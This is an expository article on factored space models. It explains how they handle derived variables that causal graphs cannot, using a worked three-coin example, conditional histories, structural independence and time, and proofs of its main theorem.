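# Factored space models: a theory of causal structure across levels of abstraction

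## Causal graphs and the problem of variables that determine other variables

Factored space models are a mathematical framework for describing what causes what. The standard tool is the causal graph, a diagram in which arrows join variables, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed from the 1980s on. Causal graphs work well when the modeller already knows the relevant variables and all of them are at one level of description, but they work badly when one variable is an exact function of others, as the temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Mayer, Wache and colleagues, 2024) replaces the graph with a different object, so that one model can include both the temperature and the energies. A small example with three coins shows the specific failure of causal graphs that motivates this replacement.

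### Variables, independence and graphs

A random variable is an attribute that takes one of several values, each with some probability. Examples are the result of a coin toss, the colour of a car and a patient's blood pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) treats a variable as a function that assigns a value to each world in a set of possible worlds. Probability textbooks call that set the sample space. A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values that several variables can take.

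Two variables are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds for someone who already knows the third. Pearl states the exact condition in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the first chapter of his book *Causality*. A is independent of B given C if, for all values a, b and c,

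P(a | b, c) = P(a | c) whenever P(b, c) > 0.

The proviso at the end, which will be important below, is needed because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined.

A causal graph is a directed graph without cycles, whose nodes are variables and whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects. In Pearl's example, the season affects whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether the pavement is slippery. The graph has no arrow from the season to slipperiness because the season affects slipperiness only through wetness.

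The missing arrows carry information about independence, and Pearl's test for extracting it is d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). The test looks at every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows on it point, and asks whether the variables one already knows block it. Three patterns decide the matter:

- Chain, A → M → B: the path is open, and knowing M blocks it.
- Fork, A ← M → B: the path is open, and knowing M blocks it.
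- Collider, A → M ← B: the path is closed, and knowing M, or anything downstream of M, opens it.

If the known variables block every path between A and B, they d-separate A from B. In Pearl's example, the season d-separates rain from the sprinkler. If we also know that the pavement is slippery, the two become dependent again, because ruling out rain then makes the sprinkler a more likely explanation.

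Two assumptions, the Markov condition and faithfulness, connect a causal graph to a probability distribution. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) gives the current definitions. Under the Markov condition, every d-separation in the graph corresponds to a conditional independence in the distribution. Faithfulness is the converse, that the distribution contains no conditional independences beyond those that d-separation implies. A graph that meets both conditions is a perfect map of the distribution, meaning that it implies exactly the conditional independences that hold.

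Perfect maps matter because they let a researcher infer causes from statistics. The chain A → M → B, its reversal and the fork all imply that A and B are independent given M, so observation alone cannot distinguish them. With a collider at M, A and B are independent but become dependent given M. A researcher who finds this pattern and trusts faithfulness can conclude without an experiment that the arrows point into M. Constraint-based algorithms, the family that Averin and colleagues survey, automate this reasoning. They start with a graph that connects every pair of variables and delete a connection whenever a test finds the pair independent given some set of the others.

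Faithfulness can fail by coincidence. In an example from Averin and colleagues, each unit of X raises Y by α, each unit of Y raises Z by β, and each unit of X also directly lowers Z by αβ. The two influences cancel exactly, so X and Z are independent although two directed paths connect them. Most researchers accept this risk. For linear models, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines that the parameter values which produce such failures form a set of measure zero, so parameters picked at random from a continuous range would produce one with probability zero. The encyclopedia therefore describes faithfulness as a methodological principle, a preference for graphs that explain an independence over graphs that merely permit it.

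That defence does not help with derived variables, meaning variables whose values are exact functions of other variables. They break faithfulness without any coincidence.

### Two coins and their mean

Suppose we toss two fair coins, X1 and X2, each of which shows 0 or 1. Let X be the pair (X1, X2), and let Y be the mean of X1 and X2. We then toss a third fair coin, N, which also shows 0 or 1, and let Z = Y + N. We can think of Y as a summary of the first two coins and Z as a noisy reading of that summary. *Factored space models* uses a mean of this kind to introduce the problem.

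| Coins X | Mean Y | Z if N = 0 | Z if N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| (1, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Three facts about independence follow from the table.

*X is independent of Z given Y.* If Y is 1/2, Z is 1/2 or 3/2 with equal probability, whichever of the two coins showed the 1. If Y is 0 or 1, only one pair of coin values is possible, so Y determines X.

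Y is independent of Z given X because X, the result of both coin flips, determines their mean, Y. Once X is known, neither Y nor Z gives any further information about the other.

*Z depends on X.* Z equals 2 only when all three coins show 1, which has a probability of 1/8. If X1 and X2 both show 1, the probability that Z equals 2 rises to 1/2.

The natural causal graph has arrows from X1 and X2 to Y and an arrow from Y to Z. It implies that X and Z are independent given Y, because every path from the coins to Z passes through Y. But it does not imply that Y and Z are independent given X, because an arrow joins Y directly to Z, and conditioning on other variables cannot block a single arrow. If the arrow from Y to Z is replaced with arrows from the coins to Z, the graph implies that Y and Z are independent given X, but no longer that X and Z are independent given Y. Removing every arrow into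 Z gives a graph that implies both independences, but it also implies that Z is independent of the coins, which is false.

All three facts hold whatever the coins' biases, as long as each coin can land both ways. The functional relation between X and Y produces the extra independence at every setting of the parameters. This failure of faithfulness therefore differs from the one with cancelling paths, where the slightest change to one parameter restores faithfulness.

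### The intersection axiom

No other causal graph works either, even with the arrows reversed or with N or a hidden cause added as a node. This follows from a rule about independence called the intersection axiom. It states that if A is independent of B given D, and independent of D given B, then A is independent of B and D taken together. (The general version also conditions on a further set of variables throughout.) In Pearl's gloss, if B is irrelevant to A once we know D, and D is irrelevant to A once we know B, then neither is relevant to A at all.

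D-separation always satisfies this axiom, and the proof for this case is short. Consider any causal graph that contains X1, X2, Y and Z, possibly with other nodes. Assume that Y d-separates Z from the coins and that the coins d-separate Z from Y. Suppose, for contradiction, that there is an open path from Z to X1, X2 or Y when we condition on nothing.

1. With nothing known, every collider closes its path. The open path therefore contains no collider.
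2. Walk along it from Z and stop at the first node that is X1, X2 or Y. The stretch behind has no collider on it, and none of X1, X2 and Y lies in its interior.
3. If the walk stopped at a coin, then knowing Y does not block the stretch, because Y is not on it. This contradicts the assumption that Y d-separates Z from the coins.
4. If the walk stopped at Y, then knowing the coins does not block the stretch, because neither coin is on it. This contradicts the assumption that the coins d-separate Z from Y.

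So no such path exists, and Z is d-separated from the coins and from Y with nothing known.

No causal graph, of any size, is a perfect map of this distribution. A perfect map would have to represent every independence that holds, so in it Y would d-separate X from Z and X would d-separate Y from Z. By the argument just given, X and Z would then be d-separated without conditioning on anything, and so independent by the Markov condition. But X and Z are dependent, because the chance that Z = 2 is 1/8 in general and 1/2 when both coins show 1.

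Ordinary statistical independence can violate a rule that d-separation cannot, and the proviso about positive probability explains how. Write out the two conditional independences. Since X is independent of Z given Y, P(z | x, y) = P(z | y). Since Y is independent of Z given X, P(z | x, y) = P(z | x). Put together, they give

P(z | x) = P(z | y) for every pair of values x and y that can occur together.

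If every x could occur with every y, we could fix y and vary x to show that P(z | x) is the same for all x, so Z would be independent of X, as the axiom requires. With the coins, X has four values and Y has three, but only four of the twelve combinations are possible. The pair (1, 1) occurs only with the mean 1, and (0, 0) only with the mean 0. The equations make the probability of Z = 2 given (1, 1) equal to its probability given a mean of 1, but they don't relate it to the probability of Z = 2 given (0, 0).

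Pearl lists the intersection axiom as valid for strictly positive distributions. Elsewhere in the chapter he describes these as "involving no logical or definitional constraints", and defining one variable as the mean of others imposes such a constraint. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) examines the axiom's failures for three binary variables, which have eight joint outcomes, and finds them only where some of the eight have probability zero. In one of its patterns, the only possible outcomes are the four in which two of the variables agree, so one is a copy of the other, which is about the simplest kind of derived variable.

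The axiom can still hold when some combinations of values have probability zero. It holds if a chain of possible combinations leads from any value of X to any other (this x occurs with that y, which also occurs with another x, and so on), because the equations then extend to every value. If Y is an exact function of X, each value of X occurs with only one value of Y, so no chain connects values of X that give different values of Y. The values of X then fall into separate groups, one for each value of the function, and the distribution of Z can differ between groups.

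A constraint-based algorithm gets the coin example wrong even when its independence tests make no errors. It removes the edges between the coins and Z, because the coins and Z are independent given Y. It then removes the edge between Y and Z, because they are independent given the coins. The resulting graph leaves Z unconnected to any other variable, although Y partly determines Z.

### How much this matters

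An obvious solution is to leave out some of the variables. Without Y, the graph with arrows from both coins to Z is a perfect map, and without the coins, so is a graph with an arrow between Y and Z. Each level of description works by itself, and the problem arises when a model contains both levels together with something that depends on them. Users of causal graphs have long known to avoid this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists variables that are not "appropriately distinct" among the cases where even the Markov condition typically fails. Its example forms two sums from three independent quantities. The sums share one of the quantities, so they are dependent, but neither causes the other.

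The advice to choose distinct variables assumes that the researcher knows which ones to keep. A post on the forum LessWrong, *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, shows how the choice can go wrong. In its example, total cholesterol is the sum of two components, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on the risk of heart disease. Studies that change total cholesterol through diet reach conflicting results, because different diets can produce the same total from different mixtures of the two. A model with both components gives consistent answers. For some other disease, only the total might matter, and then it would be the better variable. A researcher who does not yet know which case applies would like to include the total and its components in one model, but a causal graph cannot handle that combination.

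Such combinations are common. Equations in physics fix some quantities in terms of others, and a computer program calculates most of its variables from earlier ones. What an image shows depends on its pixels, and the temperature of a gas depends on the energies of its particles. *Factored space models* takes examples from all of these areas. Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting causal models* adds examples from the human sciences, where one can describe a person by firing neurons or by beliefs and desires, and an election by individual voters or by blocs such as "midwestern blue-collar workers". In each pair, the coarse description is, at least ideally, a function of the fine one.

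The word "ideally" is a necessary qualification. In the 2021 AXRP podcast interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, the host Daniel Filan objected that guesses can be wrong, so a person's model of the world is not strictly a deterministic function of the world. Garrabrant agreed. Formally, a little noise is enough to make the causal graph work. If Y were the mean of the coins plus a tiny random error, Y would carry slightly more information about Z than the coins do, and the graph that runs from the coins through Y to Z would be a perfect map.

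This helps little in practice, because a test with limited data will miss such a weak dependence, and the algorithm will then delete a true connection. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) also describes near-deterministic relations as expected wherever a dataset contains almost indistinguishable quantities, such as measurements at neighbouring grid points in Earth system science.

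Pearl's theory also allows for determinism. In its structural equation models, each variable is a function of its causes, and some models have no random terms. Garrabrant's complaint in the interview was only that in the parts of the theory that allow variables to determine one another, "the ability to do inference is much worse", meaning the ability to infer causes from statistical data. Experiments that intervene on the variables would provide information that observation lacks. Researchers have also proposed a stronger graphical test, D-separation with a capital D, which takes account of known functional relations.

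### From finite factored sets to factored space models

The framework began as an attempt to infer causes with fewer assumptions than Pearl's method, a more ambitious goal than handling a mean. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, observed that Pearl's method needs a list of variables as well as statistics, and that its conclusions depend heavily on the list. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom, for example, may reason flawlessly afterwards but from the wrong variables. Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, wanted a method that let the reasoner compare different ways of dividing a situation into variables.

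Garrabrant started with a finite sample space and a probability distribution on it, without a list of variables. Every way of sorting the outcomes into groups then counts as a variable, whose value is the group containing the actual outcome. The three coins above have eight joint outcomes, which can be sorted into groups in 4,140 ways. Many of the resulting variables are exact functions of others, and the variable that puts each outcome in its own group determines all the rest. He concluded that Pearl's method, as the early chapters of *Causality* present it, "lacks tools" for such derived variables unless one has data from interventions.

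Garrabrant's answer was the finite factored set, which dispenses with the graph and instead expresses the sample space as a Cartesian product, the set of all combinations of one element from each of several smaller sets. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the *Alignment Newsletter*, compared it to deep learning, in which a network finds useful features of its data without a human listing them. In existing models of causal inference, Shah wrote, the features are already given. Shah added that a causal graph covers independence only among the variables included in it, whereas Garrabrant's analysis applies to any question one can ask about the sample space.

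Garrabrant's 2021 paper states its theory in terms of partitions, which are ways of sorting a set into groups. In December 2024, he, Matthias Mayer, Magdalena Wache, Leon Lang, Sam Eisenstat and Holger Dell published *Factored space models*, which develops the theory further and restates it in terms of random variables, the language of the causal-graph literature.

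## Factored spaces, histories and structural independence

A factored space model starts from a list of independent sources of variation and treats every other variable as a function of them. In the three-coin example, the sources are the three tosses, and the pair X, the mean Y and the noisy reading Z are functions of the tosses. To check whether two variables are independent, one lists the tosses each depends on and sees whether the lists overlap. This is easy when nothing is known about the outcome. Conditioning on a third variable can link sources that were independent before, and several of the framework's definitions handle that case.

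### Factored spaces

A factored space is a finite sample space that is a Cartesian product:

Ω = Ω1 × Ω2 × … × Ωn.

The sets Ω1 to Ωn are its factors, and an outcome ω is a list (ω1, …, ωn) with one entry from each factor. For the three coins, Ω is {0, 1} × {0, 1} × {0, 1}, which has eight outcomes. In the outcome (1, 0, 1), X1 and N show 1 and X2 shows 0.

Each factor has a background variable Ui, whose value is the outcome's entry for that factor, so Ui(ω) = ωi. Here the background variables are X1, X2 and N. Any other function on Ω is also a random variable. A variable A is derived from B if A = g(B) for some function g. For example, Y is derived from X, and Z is derived from Y and N together. The background variables together determine the outcome, so every variable on Ω is derived from the full set of them, and the framework needs no special rule for a mean or a total.

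A probability distribution P factorizes over Ω if it makes the background variables independent:

P(ω) = P(U1 = ω1) × … × P(Un = ωn) for every outcome ω.

The framework considers only factorizing distributions. In the example, the biases of the three coins determine such a distribution, whereas an arbitrary distribution on eight outcomes has seven free parameters. Variables other than the factors can still depend on one another, but only through factors they share.

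The same set can be written as a product in many ways. Garrabrant counted 1,681 factorizations of a set with eight elements, including the trivial one with a single factor. A set with a prime number of elements has only the trivial factorization. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not list the number of factorizations for sets of each size until Garrabrant added the sequence in April 2021.

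### Models of observed data

The possible observations in a study often do not form a useful product. Someone who records only Z has five possible observations (0, 1/2, 1, 3/2 and 2), and five is prime. The framework deals with this by keeping the factored space separate from the observations. A factored space model consists of a factored space Ω and a function f from Ω to the set of possible observations. It must be able to reproduce the observed distribution, so there has to be a factorizing distribution P with

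P(f(ω) = o) = the observed probability of o, for every possible observation o.

A variable is observed if f(ω) always determines its value, and unobserved otherwise. Suppose a researcher records Y and Z but never sees the coins. Then f maps the eight outcomes to six possible observations by merging (0, 1) with (1, 0). Y and Z are observed, and so is N, because N = Z − Y. X1 and X2 are unobserved, although the researcher can work them out when Y is 0 or 1. Unobserved variables have the same role as hidden causes in a causal graph.

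Every observed distribution has at least one model, because one can take the whole set of possible observations as a single factor and let f leave each observation unchanged. With only one factor, the requirement that the distribution factorize rules nothing out. Like a causal graph with an arrow between every pair of variables, this trivial model fits any distribution and implies very few independences.

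### Histories

When nothing is known about the outcome, the history of a variable A, written H(A), is the smallest set of factors that determines A's value. If we name each factor after its background variable, the history of Y is {X1, X2} and the history of Z is {X1, X2, N}. The histories of Y and N have no factor in common, so Y and N are independent, while the histories of Y and Z share X1 and X2.

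This definition fails once we learn something about the outcome. Suppose we toss two coins, X1 and X2, and learn that they match. Only (0, 0) and (1, 1) remain possible, so each coin now determines the other. But each coin also still determines itself, so if a history only had to determine the variable, we could assign {X1} to X1 and {X2} to X2, and wrongly conclude that the coins are independent given the match. The smallest set would also not be unique, because either {X1} or {X2} would determine X1.

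The missing requirement is called disintegration. Let E be an event, meaning a set of outcomes, and let J be a set of factors. Write E(J) for the combinations of values that the factors in J take within E, and E(rest) for the combinations that the remaining factors take. Then J disintegrates E if

E = E(J) × E(rest).

Equivalently, J disintegrates E exactly when, for any two outcomes in E, combining the J entries of one with the remaining entries of the other gives an outcome that is also in E. This test is often easier to apply. Garrabrant's 2021 paper calls the combining operation a chimera function. He interprets the condition as meaning that conditioning on E does not entangle any factor in J with any factor outside J.

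With the matching coins, splicing (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives (0, 1), which is not a match, so neither {X1} nor {X2} disintegrates the event.

Two more definitions complete the construction:

- J *generates* A given E if J disintegrates E and, among the outcomes in E, the values of the factors in J determine A.
- The *history* of A given E, written H(A | E), is the smallest set of factors that generates A given E.

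Given that the coins match, only {X1, X2} generates X1. The empty set disintegrates every event, but it determines only variables that are constant on the event, and X1 can still be 0 or 1. The history of X1 therefore now contains two factors instead of one. The same is true of X2, so the histories now overlap, as they should. If E is the whole of Ω, every set of factors disintegrates it, and the definition reduces to the simpler one.

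A smallest generating set always exists, because if J and K both generate A given E, so does their intersection. The proof follows Garrabrant's and uses splicing twice. Let s and t be any two outcomes in E.

1. Build r from the K entries of s and the other entries of t. Since K generates A, r lies in E and A has the same value at r as at s.
2. Build q from the J entries of r and the other entries of t. Since J generates A, q lies in E and A has the same value at q as at r, and so as at s.
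3. The outcome q has the entries of s on the factors that belong to both J and K, and the entries of t everywhere else. Splicing along the intersection therefore never leaves E and always preserves the value of A at s, which is what generating A requires.

Matthias Mayer's bachelor's thesis, presented in the forum post *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets*, gives another definition of conditional histories that is easier to calculate with. It treats the event as a smaller factored space. Any event E divides the factors into blocks, which are the smallest nonempty sets of factors that disintegrate it, and E is the product of the combinations it allows for each block. H(A | E) consists of all the factors in the blocks that A depends on within E. If E is the event that the two coins match, the coins form a single block, so anything that depends on one of them has both in its history.

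With histories defined, the framework's replacement for d-separation takes one line. A and B are structurally independent given D if, for every value d that D can take,

H(A | D = d) and H(B | D = d) have no factor in common.

### The mean of two coins again

The table gives the histories in the three-coin example under four states of knowledge. The case Y = 1 is like Y = 0, except that both coins show 1 instead of 0.

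| What is known | Blocks of factors | History of X | History of Y | History of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {X1}, {X2}, {N} | {X1, X2} | {X1, X2} | {X1, X2, N} |
| Y = 0 | {X1}, {X2}, {N} | empty | empty | {N} |
| Y = 1/2 | {X1, X2}, {N} | {X1, X2} | empty | {N} |
| X = (0, 1), or any other pair | {X1}, {X2}, {N} | empty | empty | {N} |

If Y is 0, both coins must show 0, so X is constant and its history is empty. If Y is 1/2, the coins show (0, 1) or (1, 0). Splicing these two outcomes gives (0, 0) or (1, 1), neither of which has a mean of 1/2, so the coins form one block, and X depends on it. Z is 1/2 + N, which depends only on the third toss.

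We can read both conditional independences from the table. Given any value of Y, the history of X is either empty or {X1, X2}, and the history of Z is {N}. These never overlap, so X and Z are structurally independent given Y. Given any value of X, the history of Y is empty, so Y and Z are structurally independent given X. Without conditioning, the histories of X and Z both contain X1 and X2, so X and Z are not structurally independent. The intersection axiom rules out this combination, and no causal graph can represent it. Structural independence violates the axiom here, which is necessary to match the coins' actual behaviour.

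The result depends on using three factors. In the trivial model, whose only factor is the set of eight outcomes, Y and Z are still structurally independent given X, because Y is constant once X is known. But X and Z are not structurally independent given Y, because when Y is 1/2 both still vary and both depend on the single factor. The trivial model therefore represents the independences that follow from one variable determining another, but not those that come from separate sources of variation.

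Structural independence given a variable requires histories to be disjoint for every value of that variable. Y and N, for example, are independent at the outset but not given Z. If Z is 0, 1/2, 3/2 or 2, we can calculate both Y and N, so their histories are empty and therefore disjoint. If Z is 1, either both coins show 0 and N is 1, or both coins show 1 and N is 0. All three factors then form one block, which is the history of both Y and N, so Y and N are not structurally independent given Z.

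### Structural and accidental independence

Two variables can be independent under a particular distribution without being structurally independent. For example, suppose X1 and X2 are two coin tosses and V is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The history of X1 is {X1} and the history of V is {X1, X2}. Both contain X1, so X1 and V are not structurally independent. But if X2 is fair, they are statistically independent, because X2 matches X1 with probability 1/2 whatever X1 shows.

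The independence disappears if we bias the second coin even slightly. If X2 shows 1 with probability 0.51, the probability that V = 0 is 0.51 when X1 shows 1 and 0.49 when X1 shows 0.

If X2 stays fair, X1 and V remain independent even when the first coin is biased, because the probability that V = 0 given the value of X1 depends only on the second coin. The bias instead makes V and X2 dependent.

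Accidental independences of this kind are fragile. If we plot the two coins' biases as a point in a square, X1 and V are independent only on the line where X2 is fair and on the two edges where X1 always lands the same way, which together have no area. Mayer shows in *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) that accidental independences are rare in general. Structural independence, by contrast, holds regardless of the biases. It is equivalent to statistical independence under every factorizing distribution, by a theorem from Garrabrant's 2021 paper.

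Users of causal graphs assume faithfulness and ignore exact cancellations for the same reason. But in the mean example, the independence of Y and Z given X counts as a coincidence under a causal graph, whereas a factored space model implies it.

Whether an independence is accidental also depends on the choice of factors. The four outcomes of two tosses form a product with either X1 and X2 or X1 and V as background variables, since the first coin and the XOR together determine the second coin. In the second factored space, X1 and V are structurally independent, but X1 and X2 are not. If X2 is fair, both spaces fit the data, and we cannot tell from the statistics alone whether X2 or V is the more basic variable. If X2 has a 51 percent bias, X1 and V are dependent (unless X1 always lands the same way), which rules out the second space.

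### Structural time

Histories also give an ordering of variables. A is structurally before B if H(A) is contained in H(B), and strictly before B if H(B) also contains another factor. In the three-coin example, X1 is strictly before Y, and Y is strictly before Z. X1 and N are not ordered, because neither history contains the other.

X and Y have the same history, so each is before the other, but neither is strictly before. A causal graph, by contrast, would have arrows from the coins to their mean. A derived variable never comes strictly after the variable it is derived from, because any factors that determine the original also determine anything calculated from it. Z comes strictly after Y only because its history also includes the third toss.

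This ordering can differ from chronological order. If someone makes a perfect copy of X1 a year after the toss, the copy has the same history as X1, so the framework treats the two as simultaneous. One could reasonably object that "time" is a misleading name for a comparison of the factors that variables depend on.

Garrabrant's defence of the name relies on the lemma that A is before B exactly when every variable structurally independent of B is also structurally independent of A. This restates the definition without mentioning factors. If H(A) is contained in H(B), any history disjoint from H(B) is also disjoint from H(A), which proves one direction. For the other, suppose H(A) contains a factor that H(B) lacks. That factor's background variable has only the factor itself as its history, so it is structurally independent of B but not of A.

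In the example, N is structurally independent of Y but not of Z, which shows that Z is not before Y. Garrabrant considers this way of understanding time natural even outside his framework. He also points out that a variable's history consists of exactly the factors whose background variables are before it, though he admits that justifying the word "history" this way is circular.

The lemma covers every variable on Ω, including unobserved ones. A researcher who can examine only some of them can use it to rule out that A is before B, by finding a variable that is independent of B but not of A. Failing to find such a variable does not establish that A is before B, because an unobserved one might meet the condition.

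### The vocabulary of 2021 and of 2024

The 2024 paper presents nearly the same theory as Garrabrant's original, under different names. A finite factored set is a finite set with a collection of partitions, called factors, such that choosing one group from each partition always picks out exactly one element.

| Finite factored sets (2021) | Factored space models (2024) | Three-coin example |
|---|---|---|
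| Finite factored set | Factored space | The eight outcomes |
| Partition | Random variable | Y, which sorts the outcomes into three groups |
| Factor | Background variable | X1 |
| Coarser partition | Derived variable | Y, derived from X |
| Common refinement of partitions | Variables taken together | X, made up of X1 and X2 |
| Orthogonality | Structural independence | Y and N |
| Conditional orthogonality | Structural independence given a variable | X and Z given Y |
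| Time | Structural time | Y is before Z |

The word "factor" may confuse readers, because in 2021 it meant a partition and in 2024 it means one of the sets in the product. Partitions ignore the labels of values. The mean and the sum of the coins are different random variables, but in the 2021 theory they are the same partition because they group the outcomes in the same way. Garrabrant's slides for a talk on the theory match its terms to Pearl's. Time corresponds to a path between nodes, orthogonality to having no common ancestor, and conditional orthogonality to d-separation.

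*Factored space models* describes its models as a reframing of finite factored set models. It keeps the definitions of history, independence and time, as well as the lemma about time. One difference in presentation is that it defines disintegration separately, whereas the 2021 paper builds it into the formula for generation.

The switch from partitions to functions and Cartesian products came from Mayer's thesis. The thesis also solved a problem Garrabrant had left open, by proving that inference in the framework is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always settle it. It also converted Pearl's causal graphs into factored spaces and defined interventions in those spaces. The 2024 paper builds on this work and adds a fuller comparison with causal graphs. *A Theory of Structural Independence* drops the restriction to finite sample spaces. It uses "random index sets", which are sets of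 factors that can change with the outcome, as the history of X given Y does in the coin example.

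## What is proved, and how the framework compares with causal graphs

The main theorem of *Factored space models* connects structural independence, which is defined by disjoint histories in a factored space, to independence in probability distributions. For any variables A, B and D on a factored space, A and B are structurally independent given D if and only if A is independent of B given D under every distribution that factorizes over the space. Soundness means that structural independence implies independence under all these distributions, and completeness is the converse. D-separation has a theorem of the same form, but that theorem applies only to variables that are nodes of the graph.

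Garrabrant published the first proof in 2021, and Mayer later found a more elegant one. It begins by replacing variables with events. A variable's history is the union of the histories of its individual values, so it is enough to consider two events, F and G, given a third event, E. Independence then means

P(F and E) × P(G and E) = P(F, G and E) × P(E),

which is trivially true if E has probability zero.

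### Soundness

Suppose the histories of F and G given E have no factor in common, and let J be the history of F. Since J disintegrates E, E is the product of a part that concerns the factors in J and a part that concerns the rest. Within E, the event F restricts only the first part and G restricts only the second. Let e1 and e2 be the probabilities of the two parts of E. If F reduces the first to f, and G reduces the second to g, then under any factorizing distribution

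- P(E) = e1 × e2
- P(F and E) = f × e2
- P(G and E) = e1 × g
- P(F, G and E) = f × g

Both sides of the independence equation are then e1 × e2 × f × g.

### Completeness

Now suppose F and G are independent given E under every factorizing distribution. We must show that their histories are disjoint. The proof uses the idea of a relevant factor. A factor is relevant to F given E if changing only that factor's probabilities can change P(F | E).

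*One change cannot affect both events.* Let P and Q be factorizing distributions that differ in a single factor and give E positive probability. Their average, R = (P + Q)/2, also factorizes, because only one factor varies. (Averaging distributions that differ in two factors would usually make those factors dependent.) F and G are therefore independent given E under P, Q and R. If we write out the equation for R, cancel the terms that are equal because of independence under P and under Q, and divide by P(E)Q(E), we get

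P(F | E) Q(G | E) + Q(F | E) P(G | E) = P(F | E) P(G | E) + Q(F | E) Q(G | E),

which rearranges to

[P(F | E) − Q(F | E)] × [P(G | E) − Q(G | E)] = 0.

So at least one of the two conditional probabilities is the same under P and Q.

*No factor is relevant to both events.* The equation allows a factor to affect F for some pairs of distributions and G for others. Suppose that changing the factor from its probabilities in P to those in Q changes P(F | E). By continuity, the same is true of all sufficiently similar pairs, so by the equation none of them changes the probability of G given E. Now let P′ and Q′ be any other pair that differs only in this factor. We can move gradually from the first pair to the second by mixing the probabilities of each factor in proportions 1 − λ and λ. The probability of any event is then a polynomial in λ, and so is the difference between the two conditional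 probabilities of G once we clear the denominators. This polynomial is zero for all small λ, and a polynomial with infinitely many zeros is zero everywhere. Setting λ = 1 gives P′(G | E) = Q′(G | E).

*The relevant factors are exactly the history.* A factor outside the history of F cancels out of P(F | E), so it is irrelevant. The converse is harder, and the proof shows that the relevant factors generate F given E:

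1. Fixing the irrelevant factors at any values compatible with E leaves P(F | E) unchanged. F is therefore independent of those factors given E.
2. Let G be the event that the irrelevant factors take particular values. By the previous argument, every factor relevant to F is irrelevant to G. Applying step 1 to G shows that the irrelevant factors are independent of the relevant ones given E.
3. Under a distribution that gives every outcome positive probability, this independence is possible only if E is a product of the two groups' values. The relevant factors therefore disintegrate E.
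4. Take two outcomes in E that differ only in irrelevant factors. Putting all the probability on one or the other gives F the same probability, 0 or 1, so F contains both outcomes or neither.

The history is the smallest generating set, so it contains no irrelevant factors. Since no factor is relevant to both F and G, their histories are disjoint.

The polynomial argument also gives a stronger theorem. For an independence to be structural, it is enough that it holds throughout some non-empty open set of factorizing distributions, such as all those within a tiny distance of a given one, rather than under every factorizing distribution. The accidental independence between the first coin and the XOR of both coins fails this test because it requires the second coin to be exactly fair. A dataset only provides an estimate of one distribution, so someone who finds an independence in data still needs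 an assumption like faithfulness to conclude that it is structural.

### Building a factored space from a causal graph

The smallest graph with an arrow is A → B. If both variables are binary, the factored space has one factor for A and two for B. B0 is the value B takes if A is 0, and B1 is the value it takes if A is 1. The table lists the four combinations of B0 and B1. Each can occur with either value of A, so the space has eight points.

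| B0 | B1 | B if A = 0 | B if A = 1 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B is always 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | B copies A |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | B is the opposite of A |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | B is always 1 |

The three factors' probabilities correspond to P(A = 1), P(B = 1 | A = 0) and P(B = 1 | A = 1), the numbers that specify the distribution in the graph. *Factored space models* describes the correspondence as one to one, which is slightly too strong, because if A is always 1, the bias of B0 doesn't affect the observations. But every distribution that fits the graph comes from at least one factorizing distribution, which is all the results below require.

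In general, each node gets one factor for every combination of its parents' values. Three properties carry over from the graph:

- A distribution factorizes over the graph exactly when the factored space can model it.
- One set of nodes d-separates two others exactly when those two are structurally independent given the first.
- One node is an ancestor of another exactly when it is strictly before it in structural time.

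In the example, the history of A is {A} and the history of B is {A, B0, B1}, so A is strictly before B.

The chain A → M → B shows how d-separation carries over. Its five factors are A, M0, M1, B0 and B1. If we learn that M is 1, then either A is 0 and M0 is 1, or A is 1 and M1 is 1. This ties A, M0 and M1 together in one block, which becomes the history of A. Given M = 1, B equals B1, so its history is {B1}. The two histories are disjoint, which agrees with d-separation, since M blocks the chain.

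The paper presents the classical theorem about d-separation as a special case of its own theorem. But the proof it gives that d-separation carries over to factored space models uses the classical theorem, so deriving the classical theorem this way would be circular. The paper mentions that a direct proof is possible, which would remove the circularity.

The construction can produce very large spaces. A binary node with k binary parents needs 2^k factors, which is no more than the number of entries in its probability table, but those factors have 2^(2^k) possible combinations of values. With three parents, the node has eight factors and 256 combinations. With ten, it has 1,024 factors and 2^1024 combinations, so the points of the space are too numerous to list.

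The construction also inherits a graph's failure to represent deterministic relationships. For the graph that runs from two coins through their mean Y to Z, it gives Y four factors of its own, as if Y could vary when the coins are fixed. Y and Z are therefore not structurally independent given the coins. The framework improves on the graph only if the modeller makes Y a function of the coins from the start.

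### Intersection and composition

Statistical independence, d-separation and structural independence all satisfy the four basic rules that define a semigraphoid. One of these rules is that if A is independent of B, then B is independent of A. The three relations differ on two further rules.

| Rule | Statistical independence | d-separation | Structural independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Can fail | Always holds | Can fail |
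| Composition | Can fail | Always holds | Always holds |

The intersection axiom prevents any causal graph from fitting the mean example. The composition axiom states that if A is independent of B and of D separately, then A is independent of B and D together.

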